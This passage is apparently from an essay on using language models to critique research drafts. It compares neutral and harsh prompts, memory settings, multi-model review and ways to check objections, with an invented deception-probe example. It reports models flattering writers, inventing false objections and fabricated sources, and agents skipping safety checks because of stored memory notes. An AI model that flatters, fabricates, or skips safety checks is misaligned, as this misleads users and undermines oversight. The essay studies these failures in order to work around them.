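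People may also like objective feedback less. In a separate study, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss political topics with the same four assistants. Participants rated the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Its average score for respect was 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for the most flattering assistant.

The writing result may not carry over to research drafts. There is little for a critic to find in a complaint about headphones, which most adults can write competently. A research paper can contain an error that invalidates its conclusion, and catching it could be worth more than any amount of polish. A rubric for short emails would not measure that benefit. The objective assistant also had instructions to stay respectful and avoid needless harshness, so it was much gentler than Nanda's prompts.

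False objections could also do more harm in research than in an email, where accepting a bad suggestion leaves the writer with a slightly odd email. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewed other models' solutions to maths problems. Some reviewers claimed to find errors in correct derivations and proposed changes that led away from the right answer. The weakest reviewer made the opposite mistake, approving a solution that gave 6 when the correct answer was 133.

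## How do you run a harsh critique and sort the objections?

A harsh prompt only produces a list of possible faults, and most of the work comes afterwards, when the writer finds out which of them are real. A sensible order is:

1. Choose one claim or passage for the model to criticise.
2. Give the model the papers and data it needs to judge that claim.
3. Open a new chat with persistent memory off.
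4. Ask a neutral question and a harsh one side by side.
5. Make the model quote the passage behind each objection and say what would follow if the objection were right.
6. Have a second model check the objections.
7. Test each objection or discard it.
8. Take what is left to a person who knows the field.

Nanda recommends most of these steps, though not as a single routine. The others come from people who use models in similar ways or are inferences from the experiments.

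### Before the prompt

The writer needs a draft first, preferably one without AI text. Columbia University's *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication*, which covers John Hewitt's research group, requires people to write every first draft without AI. Hewitt often notices a mathematical detail he has glossed over only when he types out the equations. He also finds that AI wording anchors writers, even if they edit it heavily.

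Nanda tells researchers to reduce a paper to between one and three claims, and to ask how each claim could be false even if the evidence is true. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he says he can comment on an outline much faster than on eight pages of dense prose. Giving an LLM a single claim to criticize is an inference from this advice, but asking for comments on everything leaves a lot to sort. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) tested AI review on 20 computer architecture submissions. The AI reviews included most of the human reviewers' comments, plus between 4 and 54 others per paper.

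Nanda advises giving the model the relevant papers. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a more elaborate version of this. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches and funds global health programmes, had an AI tool summarise the literature in 15 to 20 pages. GiveWell then gave a model this summary, its own report and internal documents, and asked for criticism. The model still often objected to data or methods that GiveWell doesn't use. It also couldn't work properly with GiveWell's spreadsheets, so it seems wise to paste the few numbers that a claim depends on into the chat as plain text.

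The advice to turn memory off is mostly inferred from the finding that stored notes can cause false objections. Memory can also reveal who wrote the draft. In *When you should lie to the language model*, Goedecke recommends pretending that someone else wrote the work. He checked that post in an "incognito" chat because he was afraid the model would remember the trick.

Thomas (2026), in *How I use AI on this blog*, starts a fresh chat but leaves memory on, because Claude's memory already records that he wants to hear about technical errors, missing steps and conclusions that don't follow. A writer can get the same benefit with memory off by putting those preferences in the prompt. Checking the memory notes for anything suspicious is a poor substitute for turning memory off. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, notes led agents to skip safety checks, and how broadly a note was worded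 did not consistently predict how often they skipped them.

### Two prompts side by side

Nanda told Wiblin that he likes AI Studio, a Google website for using Gemini, because it can show two responses side by side. The user can compare a brutal prompt with a lighter one and see whether the brutal one produces interesting new feedback. The lighter prompt could be a neutral question, an inference from Dubois and colleagues' finding that questions draw less sycophancy than statements.

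An objection that appears under both prompts does not depend on the harsh wording. One that appears only under the harsh prompt could be a real flaw that the model's politeness had hidden, or it could be false. Answers to the same prompt also vary by chance, so it helps to run each prompt twice before concluding much from a difference.

Goedecke uses third-party framing with very little hostility. He tells the model that he did not write the post and that it can be as critical as it needs to be. In his experience, just asking for critical feedback "doesn't work very well", because the model offers only enough criticism to satisfy the request. Once he pretended that someone else had written the post, the replies changed from praise followed by a few complaints to detailed criticism throughout.

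Goedecke, apparently writing in April 2025, attributed this to models assuming that users wrote whatever they paste in. That may be less true now, since Naveed and Fain found that telling GPT-5.4-mini the user hadn't written the text made little difference.

A writer on LessWrong was less impressed by harsh feedback. GPT-5 called their half-finished notes "thought-provoking" when asked for its opinion, while its harsh critique identified them as unfinished. But when the writer tried both requests on a finished post, they mostly disagreed with the harsh reply, which sometimes contradicted the mild one and criticised a deliberate repetition. They also doubted that they could use their own judgment to improve the prompt without building in their misconceptions. This was one person's test of two texts, which weren't presented as someone else's work, but it is useful to try the prompts on a good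 piece as well as a bad one.

The writer doesn't have to lie to the model about who wrote the draft. They can ask a neutral question that doesn't mention the author, or swap drafts with someone so that each can truthfully say that someone else wrote the one they paste in. GiveWell simply asked for criticism of its own research. It told the model to list 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the report already covered each one, and keep the 15 that were most novel and important.

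The London School of Economics suggests giving the model the role of "Reviewer 2", the proverbially harsh academic referee. Its sample prompt creates four critics, who cover methods, theory, practical impact and writing. Each must give at least two strengths and at least five criticisms. The different roles help the model find a wider range of problems, but the quota means it must produce at least 20 criticisms however good the paper is. A prompt should let the model answer that it found no serious problem.

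LSE's prompt also requires a quotation or section reference for every criticism, so that the writer can check it. This is probably the most useful line in the prompt. GiveWell also asks how much each critique would matter. The answer should be in words, not numbers, because GiveWell found that estimates such as "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" had no solid basis. GiveWell also found that demanding many outside sources at the start made the critiques worse, and that asking for them later in the same chat worked better.

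Nanda saves long prompts as snippets in Alfred, a Mac app, so he can insert them by typing a short code. In some of them, he asks the model to answer, criticise its answer and try again, and he reads only the revised version. Saving the neutral and harsh prompts together would make the neutral one harder to skip when the writer feels pessimistic.

### Several models are better at finding faults

For questions that matter, Nanda gives the same prompt to all the best current models. He then shows one of them all the answers and asks it to assess the strengths and weaknesses of each and combine them into one answer. He expects the result to be moderately better than a single model's answer.

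*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides some support for using several models. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to various models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A writer should therefore check separately for missing information that a reader would need.

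Litvak didn't count false objections, which would also accumulate as the writer adds models. Nanda's guide suggests that a point that appears in two original answers is probably not a hallucination. The writer can reasonably check shared objections first but shouldn't discard the rest, because an objection that only one model raised may be a real problem that the others missed. If a model combines the answers, the writer should tell it to keep those objections.

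### Which objections are right?

GiveWell's results suggest how much sorting to expect. Its researchers found that about 85% of the critiques were unlikely to affect their conclusions or rested on misunderstandings. Staff spent about 75 minutes on each report, including an hour reviewing the output. If two out of 15 critiques are useful, that is more than half an hour of staff time per useful critique. GiveWell's informal impression in December 2025 was that the useful share had risen to about 30%.

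That can still be a good use of time. One of the model's objections was that programmes for malnourished children weigh them on admission, when they are at their worst, so some would gain weight even without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimates. GiveWell learned little from the method about bed nets, which it had already researched thoroughly.

Using a second model, as Nanda suggests, could reduce the work, but the second model also makes mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), about 9% of the false objections from models reviewing another model's work seemed to come from the reviewer's own training data. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it complimented Thomas on his "science fiction" because his post was dated 2026 and the model took the real date to be late 2024.

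A model's severity ratings are not much help either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that reviewers labelled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of their false ones.

A reader of GiveWell's report built a longer chain of AI agents, including a separate one to verify each critique, and described it in *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*. The verifier passed 30 of 31 critiques, and 28 of those survived a challenge from other agents. The reader admitted that the filters might be too permissive. The 90% survival rate is also not comparable with GiveWell's 15%, which was based on its own researchers' judgment.

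A neutral question is probably best for this check too, because a second model told that the objections look stupid may reject the good ones. Another model's opinion isn't enough to check an objection about arithmetic. Zubeldia and colleagues had a model turn each numerical objection into a calculation, used a second call to the model to confirm that the numbers appeared in the paper, and then ran the calculation in Python. They did this to count false objections, but a writer can use the same method on a single draft.

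The writer should start with the objections that would change the main claim, and turn each into a test, as Nanda advises. An objection can be right even when the evidence given for it is bad. The language model GiveWell used produced a reasonable objection, that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from investing in piped water, but cited focus groups that did not exist. GiveWell dismissed the focus groups but still plans to investigate the objection.

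People can find feedback helpful even when parts of it are wrong. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) surveyed authors who had used the tool on papers for two computer science conferences. More than 90% called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other found it mostly or entirely factual.

The writer should take any objection they cannot settle to a person. Nanda advises newcomers without a mentor to email the first author of a relevant paper, who is likely to have more time than a famous senior researcher, and to ask a concrete question that is quick to answer. "Would this control convince you?" is better than "What do you think of my draft?"

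### An invented example

Suppose a draft contains this claim: "A linear probe detects deception with 94% accuracy on 200 prompts, so the model represents deception linearly." The author pastes in the claim, the methods section and the number of honest and deceptive prompts, then asks a neutral question:

> How well does the evidence support this claim? For each problem, quote the passage, say what would follow if you are right, and name a check that would settle it. If there is no serious problem, say so.

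The harsh prompt has a different opening and the same instructions, so that any difference comes from the framing:

> A friend wrote this and wants brutal feedback. The claim looks wrong to me. What is wrong with it? For each problem, quote the passage, say what would follow if you are right, and name a check that would settle it. If there is no serious problem, say so.

The two prompts produce four objections between them:

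| Objection | Prompt | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the prompts may be honest, which would make 94% easy to reach | Both | Count the labels | Stands, because 180 of the 200 are honest |
| A successful probe does not show that the model itself uses this information | Both | Compare the conclusion with the experiment | Stands, so the author must narrow the claim or do another experiment |
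| The probe may detect unusual wording in the deceptive prompts | Harsh only | Train a simple classifier on the words alone | Open until the author runs it |
| The author tested the probe on its training data | Harsh only | Read the methods and search for duplicates | False, because the 200 prompts are separate from the training set |

The first objection is serious because a program that always guesses "honest" would score 90%. That program would make 20 mistakes, one for each deceptive prompt, while the probe made 12. The probe could have caught anywhere from 8 of the 20 deceptive prompts, if all its mistakes were misses, to all 20, if they were all false alarms. The author should therefore report misses and false alarms separately.

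The harsh prompt added one false objection and one that could undermine the result. The second objection is that a classifier that sees only the words might do as well as the probe, and the experiment would then give little reason to think the probe detects deception. A newcomer might not know whether this comparison is the right control, so it would be a good question for an interpretability researcher.

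### Signs that the process is failing

It's a bad sign if the objections would fit any paper, such as requests for more data or more detail. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) reports interviews with people who had received AI comments on their own peer reviews. A common complaint was that the comments were generic. One person said, "If you're going to tell me 'to be more detailed,' then tell me how." The paper also describes reviewers who ignored the comments. A generic objection can be true, but the writer can drop it if the model can't connect it to a passage and a consequence.

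A model can also raise new complaints every round. In *Arguing with an LLM*, a programmer describes a client who told a model to be critical and forwarded its replies. Each time the programmer explained why something wasn't a problem, the model found another, until it was warning about features that nobody had discussed building. Thomas has a better stopping rule. He stops when he understands exactly why he is rejecting the remaining objections, rather than waiting for the models to run out of them.

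The draft may also get blander. Thomas says ChatGPT generally suggests replacing his metaphors with mathematically rigorous prose, and that addressing every point would turn each post into "a mess of hedges and overexplanations". He asks models to identify problems but tells them not to rewrite anything. Goedecke likewise takes advice about an abrupt paragraph or a missing point, but never a suggested edit, because he would rather sound awkward than like a model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which covers a trial of AI reviews at a large conference, reports that some respondents feared authors would start writing papers to suit the AI. A writer who keeps the original draft can restore anything that was clearer or livelier before the criticism.
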